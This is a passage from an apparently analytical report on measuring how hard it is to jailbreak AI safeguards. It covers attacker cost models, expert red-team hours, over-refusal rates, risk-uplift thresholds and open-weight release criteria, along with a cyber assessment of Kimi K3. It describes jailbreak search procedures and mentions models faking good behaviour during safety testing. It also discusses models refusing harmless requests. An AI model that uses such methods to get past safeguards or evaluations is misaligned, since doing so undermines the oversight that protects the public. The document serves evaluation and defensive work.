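The appendix imagines an attacker who takes candidates in random order. The attacker screens each one on eight requests, as FAR.AI did in its first stage, and tests the survivors on more requests until one proves reliable. The expected cost is:

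cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

Confirming that a candidate is universal takes 103 requests: 8 in the short screen and 95 more if it passes. This is the smallest sample that gives an 80% chance of recognising an attack that works on 85% of requests, with a 5% risk of accepting one that works on 75%. FAR.AI's final stage used 72. The short screen avoids most of these requests. If 15% of candidates pass it, the average candidate needs 8 + 0.15 × 95 attempts, or about 22.

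As an invented example, suppose each attempt costs $0.04 and one candidate in 20 passes both steps. The attacker would then expect to make about 445 queries and spend $17.80. If the provider bans accounts after 50 suspicious queries, the same search could require nine accounts, so the query count may matter more to the attacker than the price.

The redundancy factor corrects for near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues measure how similar two jailbreaks are by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that either one uses, after leaving out any technique common to all candidates. Two jailbreaks that share three techniques and use five between them have an overlap of 0.6. For n equally reliable jailbreaks that all overlap to the same degree, the correction works out as:

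effective number of jailbreaks = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × overlap)

Ten jailbreaks with no overlap count as ten, but with an overlap of 0.6 they count as only 1.6, which raises the estimated cost by a factor of 6.4.

This correction is useful to a developer, who may be able to block ten similar jailbreaks with one fix. It makes less sense in an estimate of an attacker's costs. If one candidate in 20 works, someone who draws candidates at random will need about 20 draws, whether or not the successful ones resemble each other. The correction therefore makes a model with many similar weaknesses look more expensive to break than it is for the attacker in the appendix. It would suit a person who tries one distinct idea after another.

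### When testers find no jailbreak

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues could estimate only a minimum cost, based on the 0.3% upper bound on the share of candidates that work. If that share is p, the chance that 1,000 candidates all fail is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. This is called the rule of three because the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

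If 0.3% of candidates work, an attacker would need to try about 333 on average. FAR.AI reports that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but this is a minimum for the average cost. An attacker could spend less, because the chance of finding a working candidate within the first 100 is about 26%.

The minimum also depends on how long the testers searched. If they had tried 10,000 candidates and found nothing, the minimum would have been about ten times higher for the same model. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 figure wherever it found no jailbreak, including for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so readers can't tell from it whether Fable 5 is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

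FAR.AI's claim that costs vary by over a hundredfold should be read with similar care. Spread over 333 candidates, $14,200 is about $43 each, whereas Grok's headline figure is based on $3.65 each. Much of the hundredfold difference therefore comes from the assumed cost of testing a candidate. The success rates alone, 63 in 1,000 against at most about three, differ by at least twentyfold, which is still very large.

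Timm and colleagues state that the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and that for anyone else they serve only as a relative comparison. The figures leave out the labour of building the tools, the attacker's time and any banned accounts. They can also overstate the cost, because an attacker who copies a published jailbreak pays almost nothing, and one who needs only a few answers has no reason to run 103 tests. The figures would also halve if the provider halved its charges, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

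The cost also depends heavily on the assumed procedure. Without the short screen, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting that FAR.AI tried, which is good reason to trust the ranking more than the amounts. Grading errors could also shift the amounts.

### Expert hours

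UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This includes the time they spend thinking, which the price of queries leaves out. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the models it jailbreaks answer nearly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

| System | Kind of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system from 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
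| Another, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two providers | Biological misuse | About 30 minutes and about 5 hours |
| One model, on two kinds of request | Biological misuse and other harms | About 5 hours and about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Cyber misuse | Within hours in some testing rounds |

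The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is progress, because the second system required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model worked as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final version. Penligent, a security company, summarised OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. These seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

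FAR.AI's zero for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore proves little. FAR.AI tested the released model with attacks fixed in advance, whereas UK AISI's experts tested pre-launch versions and could adapt their attacks. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses only 59% of requests in the company's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model itself, so its filters may have stopped some of the requests that the model did not refuse. The collection consists of attacks that OpenAI already knew about, so the 91.5% figure does not estimate how Astra would fare against new ones.

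The table does not show that safeguards got weaker between the seven-hour result and the six-hour one, because the two tests covered different kinds of misuse and the time to a first success depends heavily on luck. If experts have the same chance of success in every hour, a single seven-hour search is compatible with a true average of about two to 280 hours. Luck explains the difference between ten minutes and seven hours much less well. Two equally robust systems would produce a gap that large, in that direction, in only about one in 43 pairs of searches.

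The institute's attackers also improve. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies calls the time it takes to break a model "a pretty rough metric" and says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders make progress, so a model that takes as long to break as last year's may have better safeguards. AISI attributes most of the differences in robustness between models to how much effort companies put into their defences. The models' capability matters much less. In a public hijacking contest, their scores on a science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

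Testers who find nothing can also apply the rule of three to hours. If experts have a constant chance of success and fail for H hours, the average time to success is probably at least H ÷ 3. Anthropic's red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on its final set of filters without finding a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered, which would imply an average of at least about 580 hours. This calculation favors the filters, because the hours were spread across different people.

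### Refusals of harmless requests

All of these measures would improve if the model simply refused more, so testers also need the over-refusal rate:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

Even a low rate of wrongly blocking harmless requests can affect many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will correctly block 95 and wrongly block about 4,000.

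The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 combines both kinds of error. It averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. It draws on four public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters such as political bias, where people disagree about the right answer.

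A combined score is convenient but can hide large differences between models. For example, a hypothetical score could give 70% of the weight to refusing harmful requests and 30% to answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 87.3, and a model that refuses 85% and answers 93% would score 87.4. A hospital might reasonably prefer the second model, and a company worried about weapons might prefer the first, so a release report should give both rates separately.

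Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models on local machines without external filters. The score may therefore not apply to a company that adds its own filters to a downloaded model, because those filters would probably block more harmful and harmless requests. The score still makes open-weight models look safer against private misuse than they are, because it doesn't account for retraining. CAISI likewise treats its own prompt tests as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse open weights.

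The harmless questions must be difficult enough to show whether a model refuses too often. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar ones that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. A model can learn that "killing" a computer program is harmless and still refuse a virologist's ordinary questions. Developers therefore need harmless requests from the fields their filters cover, ideally from people who work in them.

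They also need to measure over-refusal and robustness on the same version with the same filter settings. Otherwise they could report the robustness of a strict filter and the low over-refusal rate of a loose one. Both can improve at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Astra is stricter with flagged users, and some of them will be security researchers whose work looks suspicious, so the over-refusal rate should cover flagged users too.

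### A results table for a release report

A release report needs several of these measures, each with its sample size and the version tested. The table below uses invented results for one model released in two ways. It includes the accuracy the model loses under a jailbreak, the graders' error rates and the cost of removing refusals, because each can change how the other figures should be interpreted.

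| Result | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Final version, all filters on | Final weights, no filters |
| Plain harmful requests answered within 10 tries | 2 of 360 | 11 of 360 |
| Old jailbreaks that still work | 0 of 400 | 37 of 400 |
| Success per attempt, adaptive attacks | 0.6% of 50,000 messages | 9% of 20,000 messages |
| Requests answered within 100 adaptive attempts | 31% | 99% |
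| Best attack, on 72 requests not used to choose it | 25% (95% interval 16–36%) | 96% (95% interval 88–99%) |
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 0 (95% upper bound 0.3%) | 140, equivalent to about 12 distinct ones |
| Expert time to the first universal jailbreak | None in 300 hours; longest effort by one person 60 hours | 20 minutes |
| Average query or computing cost of finding one | At least $10,000 | $14 |
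| Accuracy lost under the best jailbreak | 8% | 3% |
| Harmless requests refused, ordinary users | 1.8% of 5,000 | 0.9% of 5,000 |
| Harmless requests refused, flagged users | 6.5% of 5,000 | Does not apply |
| Grader errors, checked by people | Missed 12% of successes; 2% false alarms | Missed 10% of successes; 2% false alarms |
| Cost of removing refusals by retraining | Does not apply, as customers cannot fine-tune | $200 |

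## Deciding on release

The hosted version in the example table above withstood 300 hours of expert attack, but it answered 31% of the harmful requests within 100 adaptive attempts. Managers could reasonably disagree about whether that is a pass. To decide whether to release the model, the developer needs a threshold consisting of a measure, a value, and the action the company will take if the result falls on the wrong side of that value.

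### Fixing thresholds before testing

Developers should set thresholds before the red team starts, because failing a test can delay a release. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Developers facing such a delay have a strong incentive to conclude that a bad result is acceptable.

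They can usually find support for that conclusion, because there are so many ways to measure robustness. Suppose a model's safeguards are too weak, but each of five independent measures has a 20% chance of making them look adequate by luck. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, so a developer who chooses the measure afterwards will have a pass to report more often than not. Choosing the value afterwards causes the same problem. In Anthropic's first bounty, the number of reports that described a universal jailbreak was either zero or as many as nine, depending on the definition.

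Thresholds also let outsiders check a decision, if the developer publishes them. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that developers can make release decisions transparent by setting thresholds on measurements of how well safeguards work. OpenAI said it had registered thresholds for gpt-oss but did not publish them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, states that it is too early to give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive. That is reasonable for models a year or two away, since attacks and capabilities change quickly. But a developer can set a threshold for a particular release a few weeks before testing begins. If a new kind of attack then shows that the threshold was too lenient, the developer can tighten it immediately. Loosening it should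 require a written reason and the approval of someone with no stake in the launch date.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how a developer could set such a threshold for a hosted model. It assumes that the model would be dangerous without safeguards. Otherwise, the developer could simply argue that the model can't help users cause harm.

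The developer starts by measuring the effort needed to defeat the safeguards. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and each answer is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. The developer plots the number of requests each person gets answered against the hours they spend, and adds time for account bans. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

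Several rules favour the attackers, so that the estimate errs on the side of caution. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Red-teamers can also keep resubmitting an answer until it scores well. The company pays them bonuses for success and replaces contractors who do much worse than the others. None of the red-teamers own shares in the company, because shareholders would gain from a release.

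The developer then puts the results into an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds:

risk per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

uplift = risk with the guarded assistant − risk with no assistant

The chance of success rises with the time an attacker invests, so the model averages it over how long different attackers persist. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' persistence and their chances with no assistant. Tests of dangerous capabilities help them estimate the chances with an unguarded one. The red team's curves show how much the safeguards slow the attacker down:

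chance with safeguards after (r ÷ Q + E) days = chance without safeguards after (r ÷ Q) days

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number they would make per day with an unguarded assistant, and E is the number of days they spend getting past the safeguards. If E is 60, the attacker's chance of success is what it would have been 60 days earlier without safeguards.

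Clymer and colleagues leave the risk limit and most of the inputs to the developer, so the figures below are invented. Ten novices a year try to write a destructive computer virus, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. With an unguarded assistant, a novice gets three useful answers a day, the most they assume a novice could benefit from. Getting three answers takes three days with the current safeguards and would take four with improved ones. The developer's limit is $10 million a year in added expected damage.

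| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | No assistant | Unguarded assistant | Current safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 30% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.5% | 10% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.08% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.175% |
| Expected damage per year | | $8 million | $220 million | $30 million | $17.5 million |
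| Uplift per year | | | $212 million | $22 million | $9.5 million |

With the current safeguards, a six-month attempt makes only as much progress as a two-month attempt without them, so its chance of success falls from 3% to 0.5%. These safeguards remove about 90% of the uplift, but the remaining $22 million is over the limit, so the company can't release the model. The improved safeguards bring the uplift just below the limit.

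Before testing, the developer can also run the calculation backwards to give the red team a pass mark it can measure. In this example, the safeguards need to add about one day to the time an attacker needs per answered request.

However, an average delay can be misleading. Suppose half the attackers copy a jailbreak from the internet and are not delayed at all, while the other half are delayed twice as long as before. The average delay with the current safeguards stays the same, but the uplift rises from $22 million to more than $100 million. The model therefore uses the whole distribution of delays.

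A universal jailbreak is especially damaging because an attacker only has to find it once. In one of Anthropic's bounties, participants needed an average of 27 hours to find each of four such jailbreaks. Even if a novice took several times as long, the delay would hardly matter in a six-month attempt. The safeguards then help mainly if the jailbreak soon stops working, so the imaginary company retrains daily. During the test, it also retrains its model and filters after every three answered requests. Otherwise a red-teamer could get through the whole list in an afternoon with one jailbreak, whereas a real novice would have used only a few answers before the repair.

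### How much weight the estimate can bear

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false but argue that developers can choose inputs that overstate the risk. For example, the model holds the number of attempts fixed, although a widely shared jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

The formula can also understate the risk when safeguards are very strong. If safeguards slowed attackers twelvefold, a 12-month attempt in the example would have the same chance of success as a one-month attempt without safeguards. That chance is lower than the 0.5% for an attacker with no assistant, but a real attacker would simply stop using the assistant. A developer should therefore treat the figure for no assistant as the minimum for its estimate.

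Many steps in the safety case rest mainly on expert judgement, including the claims that the test requests represent the route to harm and that no other route matters. Doubling the estimated number of attempts doubles the uplift, and experts could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of two. The paper calls its model a toy with "highly uncertain parameters" and warns that developers who choose very cautious values throughout may raise false alarms.

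The risk model is still useful because it shows which guesses determine the result. A developer whose AI model stays below the limit for every plausible number of attempts doesn't need to know the true number. But if the AI model passes only when the experts assume very few attempts, the developer hasn't shown that it is safe enough.

In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would need new evidence to make the same claim about a current model.

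The approach also works best for harms that take many requests and weeks or months to cause. If a few answers are enough to cause a disaster within days, the developer will probably respond too late, and the paper leaves this problem open.

### Keeping the decision under review

In the example, the company has to correct the problem within a month of finding that the risk is on course to exceed the limit. It can strengthen the safeguards or, if that fails, restrict access to the assistant.

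Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak that made every safeguard useless. Attackers who were partway through an attempt continued at the speed of someone with an unguarded assistant. The risk took three months to exceed the limit because even unguarded attempts take time, so a one-month deadline was short enough. The three-month figure depends on the inputs, so a developer would have to run the simulation with its own.

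Anthropic has had to make this kind of correction. A jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and the model returned in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers only the known technique, so the company still has to look for others.

Automation makes continuous testing more practical. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. The company compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. A developer with such a system can test every change to its filters without waiting for a new bounty.

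### What company policies require

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, sets a different robustness standard for each capability level. It separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do.

| What the model can do | Whom the safeguards should stop, industry-wide | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers |
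| Replace the rare experts needed to make novel ones | Well-resourced teams | Protections at least as strong as those above, for more kinds of use |
| Fully automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up | Any user, including those backed by the most powerful states | Internal red-teaming that outperforms its bounty participants |

At the first level, a developer should make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The words "reliably" and "sustainably" allow for a jailbreak that works occasionally or that the company repairs quickly. But the policy doesn't define how many hours or what success rate would count as difficult.

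Anthropic's own plan for that level is easier to test because the company can run the same attacks on its old and new filters and compare the results. However, filters that only match the old ones may not be enough for a model that could do far more damage. Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard continuously for known weapons, though it doesn't guarantee this, and it states no such expectation for novel weapons.

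The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked more like a rule. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the existing threshold, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and carried out a further capability assessment. The current policy instead calls for analysis and a strong argument. This makes it easier to take account of new kinds of evidence, but it also gives the company more room to interpret a disappointing result.

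OpenAI's rule for models with High capability also leaves room for judgement, because the company decides which safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind recommends giving testers advantages over real attackers, which makes a pass more convincing but doesn't determine which result should count as a pass.

Anthropic has also held models back without a written rule requiring it. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. It may extend that delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson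 (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

The release pause makes release depend on the quality of the filters, as a safeguard threshold should. Outsiders will be able to judge the decision to end the pause much better if Anthropic states, before it has the test results, which results would be good enough.

### A standard that can only fail a model

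People can agree more easily on what is clearly inadequate than on what is safe enough, so FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues introduced in July 2026, sets a minimum. Under the standard, developers should protect their models against a set of common jailbreaks and combinations of them, using defences that other companies have already described and deployed. No known or easily discovered version of these attacks should reliably get a model to give operational help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

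Of the four hosted models in the July comparison, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to meet this standard. Failing is strong evidence against release, because the attacks are accessible and competitors have shown that these attacks can be stopped.

Passing is much weaker evidence. The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model, and a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests doesn't count as universal. The threshold also depends on what other developers have achieved rather than on how much damage the model could do. If capabilities improve faster than safeguards across the industry, a model could meet the standard and still be too dangerous to release.

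The standard is therefore most useful as an early check, and a developer whose model passes still needs an adaptive campaign and an estimate of the risk.

### Four criteria for open weights

A developer that publishes weights can't count on filters, bans or later repairs. In the virus example, the relevant figure for an open-weight release is therefore the one without safeguards, $212 million a year, which is 21 times the limit. Developers and researchers have proposed several ways to decide when publication is still acceptable.

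**A fixed limit on worst-case capability** is the simplest release rule. The developer removes the model's refusals, trains it for the harmful task and publishes the weights only if its performance on that task stays below a set level. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss. The limit doesn't depend on safeguards that an attacker can remove or on what competitors do. But a limit with a generous margin of safety would keep many useful models private.

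Under a criterion of **resistance to a stated tampering budget**, a developer could release a more capable model if restoring its dangerous abilities would cost more than that budget. Casper and colleagues argue that a defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". The budget should match that of the best-funded group likely to publish an altered copy. Published defences fall far short of that standard, so the criterion can currently support publishing a model of limited capability but gives little reason to publish a very dangerous one.

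**Staged release** means giving partial access before publishing the weights, so that the developer can learn from early use while it still controls the model. This procedure doesn't set a standard for release, so each stage needs its own threshold for moving to the next. The stages also need to last long enough for problems to appear. Moonshot's hosted stage for Kimi K3 lasted less than two weeks, whereas in Clymer and colleagues' simulation the risk took three months to pass the limit after the safeguards failed. The developer also learns little about tampering from a hosted stage unless customers can fine-tune the model.

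Under a **marginal risk** standard, the developer could publish even a dangerous model if the release adds little to the existing danger.

### The case for marginal risk, and the rising baseline

If a model people can already download is over a fixed limit, that limit could also forbid the release of a new model that is slightly worse at everything. An attacker would gain nothing from the new model, but keeping it private would deprive hospitals, researchers and security teams of a model that might be cheaper or easier to adapt. Marginal risk gives the sensible answer here because it measures the difference that the developer's decision makes.

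Anthropic applies similar reasoning to hosted models. It argues that if one company paused to add protections while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the world could end up less safe.

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, a problem OpenAI also raised in its gpt-oss study. Suppose the open models already available add $12 million a year in expected damage, and a developer may publish any model that adds less than $10 million more. The first developer adds $8 million, which raises the total to $20 million. The second measures its model against the first and adds another $8 million. After 25 such releases, the total is $212 million, even though every developer has stayed within the limit.

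Two developers working at the same time may each compare their new model with the same older one and find a small increase in what attackers can do. If the new models have different strengths, attackers who use both may gain more than either comparison measured.

A defender of marginal risk can reply that one cautious developer won't stop the baseline from rising if the others publish anyway. This is persuasive if the developer's model is no better than those already available, but much less so if it would be the strongest open model, because releasing it would raise the baseline. The reply also depends on competitors publishing equally capable models at about the same time, which the developer should have to show.

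Between releases, society may also become better at preventing harm. Clymer and colleagues note that measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure can make attacks both less likely to succeed and less damaging. If defenders keep up, the same capability will do less harm next year, and small increases in capability will give them more time than one large increase. But the developer needs evidence that defences have improved, because a rising baseline doesn't improve them by itself.

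Measuring every release against the same fixed point makes the total increase visible. Anthropic's definition of novel weapons capability uses a similar approach. The test is whether a model can replace experts whom a team would have to recruit if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. A newer competing model can't make that threshold easier to meet. But a fixed reference point doesn't settle who should stop once the total gets too high, because the last developer to publish may have contributed very little of it.

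The baseline for an open-weight release should consist mainly of models that people can already download. A jailbroken hosted model may offer the same help as the proposed release, but its provider can later fix the jailbreak, while publishing the weights would make that help permanent. The developer should also retrain the baseline models for the harmful task as thoroughly as it retrains its own model.

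Anthropic's policy allows marginal-risk arguments but makes them harder to use without scrutiny. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on such an argument, its risk report must compare its models with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can't approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve it. These rules make it harder for a company to present a small increase in risk as proof that a model is safe, but they don't cap the total risk.

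The most defensible approach combines the criteria. If a model's worst-case capability is below a fixed limit, the developer can publish it without relying on marginal risk. If it is above the limit, the developer should rely on marginal risk only when existing open models already give attackers the same help, and should admit that the absolute risk is high.

### From findings to decisions

The tables below apply these criteria to hosted models and open-weight models. The provider of a hosted model can correct most mistakes after release, but it can't take back answers the model has already given.

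| Finding for a hosted model | What it permits | What it forbids | What the developer can still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even without safeguards, the model can't seriously help an attacker | General release | Reusing the result for a more capable successor | The model, its filters and access to it |
| The model is dangerous, and common jailbreaks reliably work | Further internal testing | General release | Everything, as the public has no access yet |
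| Common jailbreaks fail, but adaptive attackers push the estimated uplift over the limit | Access for vetted users with a legitimate need | General release | The safeguards, followed by a new round of testing |
| The estimated uplift stays below the limit, now and a month ahead | General release with continuous testing | Loosening the filters without a new estimate | Filters, accounts and access |
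| A new jailbreak after release pushes the forecast over the limit | Continued service while a repair is possible before the deadline | Unchanged service after the deadline | Filters and access, including full withdrawal |

| Finding for an open-weight model | What it permits | What it forbids | What the developer can still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case capability is below the fixed limit, with a margin | Publication | Reusing the result for a more capable successor | Future versions only |
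| Capability is over the limit, but the model resists jailbreaks | A hosted release, if the whole system passes its own tests | Publication because of refusals or filters | Everything, while the weights stay private |
| Capability is over the limit, but restoring it exceeds a novice's tampering budget | Research access under the developer's control | Publication, if a richer group could share an altered copy | The training data and the defence, before publication |
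| Capability is over the limit but no higher than that of existing open models | Publication, with the absolute risk stated and senior approval | Describing the model as safe because others are as dangerous | Future versions only |
| The hosted stage reveals a dangerous use that the tests missed | A longer hosted stage and new tests | Publication on the original date | The model and the release plan |
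| A serious weakness appears after publication | Warnings, a repaired version and help for defenders | Assuming that attackers will install the repair | Nothing in the copies people already have |

Some results will fit none of these rows because the tests were inconclusive. The red team may have run out of time while its success rate was still rising, or the range of the capability estimate may include values on both sides of the limit. With a hosted model, the developer can give a small group access and continue testing, as long as it is prepared to withdraw that access. With open weights, the developer should wait, because it can't get the weights back after publishing them, while an unnecessary delay might only postpone publication by a month.

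## Who tests, when, and what governments require

Waiting for better evidence helps only if someone has the access and time to gather it. Four kinds of testers gather this evidence, under very different conditions.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Time | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Everything, including versions without safeguards | Low, as the employer wants to launch | From training until long after release | The company decides |
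| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Limited, as the firm wants more work | Usually days or weeks | Often needs the developer's approval |
| Independent group | The public service or the published weights | High | As long as its money lasts, but mostly after release | Almost complete |
| Government institute | Whatever the developer agrees to share | No commercial stake, but political superiors | Days to months | Depends on the developer and the government |

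A developer's own staff know the system best and can fix a flaw the day they find it, so they will probably find the most flaws for the money. Outsiders are needed mainly to check that the staff tried hard enough and reported what they found. Paying outsiders complicates this check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells such audits, but the question is fair because an audit's readers can't easily tell a thorough red team from a lazy one.

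Government institutes have no sales to protect, but others can still delay their findings. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the US Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated. The article's author saw this happen while leading AI diplomacy at the State Department.

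### The access an adaptive test needs

Testers of a hosted model need access to it both with and without its filters. They also need to be exempt from account bans, and they need a record of when each ban would have happened.

Rate limits can ruin a test without anyone noticing. The first screen in FAR.AI's comparison of hosted models used 60,000 queries per model. At ten queries a minute, that would take more than four days of nonstop querying. An adaptive search is harder to speed up because each attempt depends on the reply to the last one.

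Testers should also have access to the version the public will get. OpenAI changed its safeguards for GPT-5.5 after UK AISI broke them, and the institute could not verify the final configuration. Even a day or two with the final version would have helped.

For open weights, testers need the final files before release. They can't run a tamper test through a chat window, and a hosted preview may include filters that the download lacks. They also need powerful hardware. Kimi K3, a Moonshot model with published weights, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, so few outside groups could run it, let alone retrain it. A developer worried about leaks could let testers work on its own machines, although it could then watch what they do. The developer could also publish a checksum of the tested files, a short code that changes if the files change, so that anyone could confirm that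 the released weights are the same.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 had an unusually fast outside test, and even that left little time to act on the results.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot offers Kimi K3 through its own service |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI publish a joint assessment |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights |
| 12 August | The institutes update the assessment |

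By comparison, CAISI published its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, 36 days after the weights came out in November 2025.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two hacking tests. On ExploitBench's 41 browser-exploit tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, whereas the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

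The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven.

The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task, even without an adaptive attack. This finding covers only hacking exercises. The assessment contains no results on biological or chemical weapons, or on what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

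The capability results have limits too. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. The network had a deliberate route through it, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institutes gave the model its first foothold. TechInformed adds that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 means completing less than half the work. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards off, so the results compare the models' abilities but do not show what an ordinary customer could get from each one.

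After Thursday 23 July, Moonshot had one full working day before the Monday deadline. It could still have postponed releasing the weights, which requires no engineering, or warned the people who defend networks. It might have managed a little more refusal training, but anyone with the weights could have removed it. It was too late to filter the training data, which has to happen before or during training. There was also no time for a worst-case study like the one for gpt-oss, in which OpenAI allowed itself 14 business days just to act on its reviewers' recommendations.

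There was a reasonable case for postponing the release of Kimi K3. The four models that had previously completed the simulated attack were all closed, so publishing Kimi K3 would give attackers the first open model on record that could complete it, even if hosted models were better. The UK AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A delay of a few weeks would have extended that time. But neither institute had the power to require a delay, and the assessment makes no recommendation about the release.

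UK AISI planned to run its standard hacking tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. This is a sensible way to track what open models can do, but it produces the fullest evidence after the developer has already released the weights, and the release was the only decision that evidence could have changed.

### What testers should disclose

A red team that breaks a hosted model can tell the provider privately, wait for the repair and then publish. For example, CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI repaired them within one business day. After the repair, a detailed account does little harm and helps other developers look for the same mistake.

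This sequence doesn't work for published weights, because a jailbreak for them stays useful for as long as anybody keeps an old copy.

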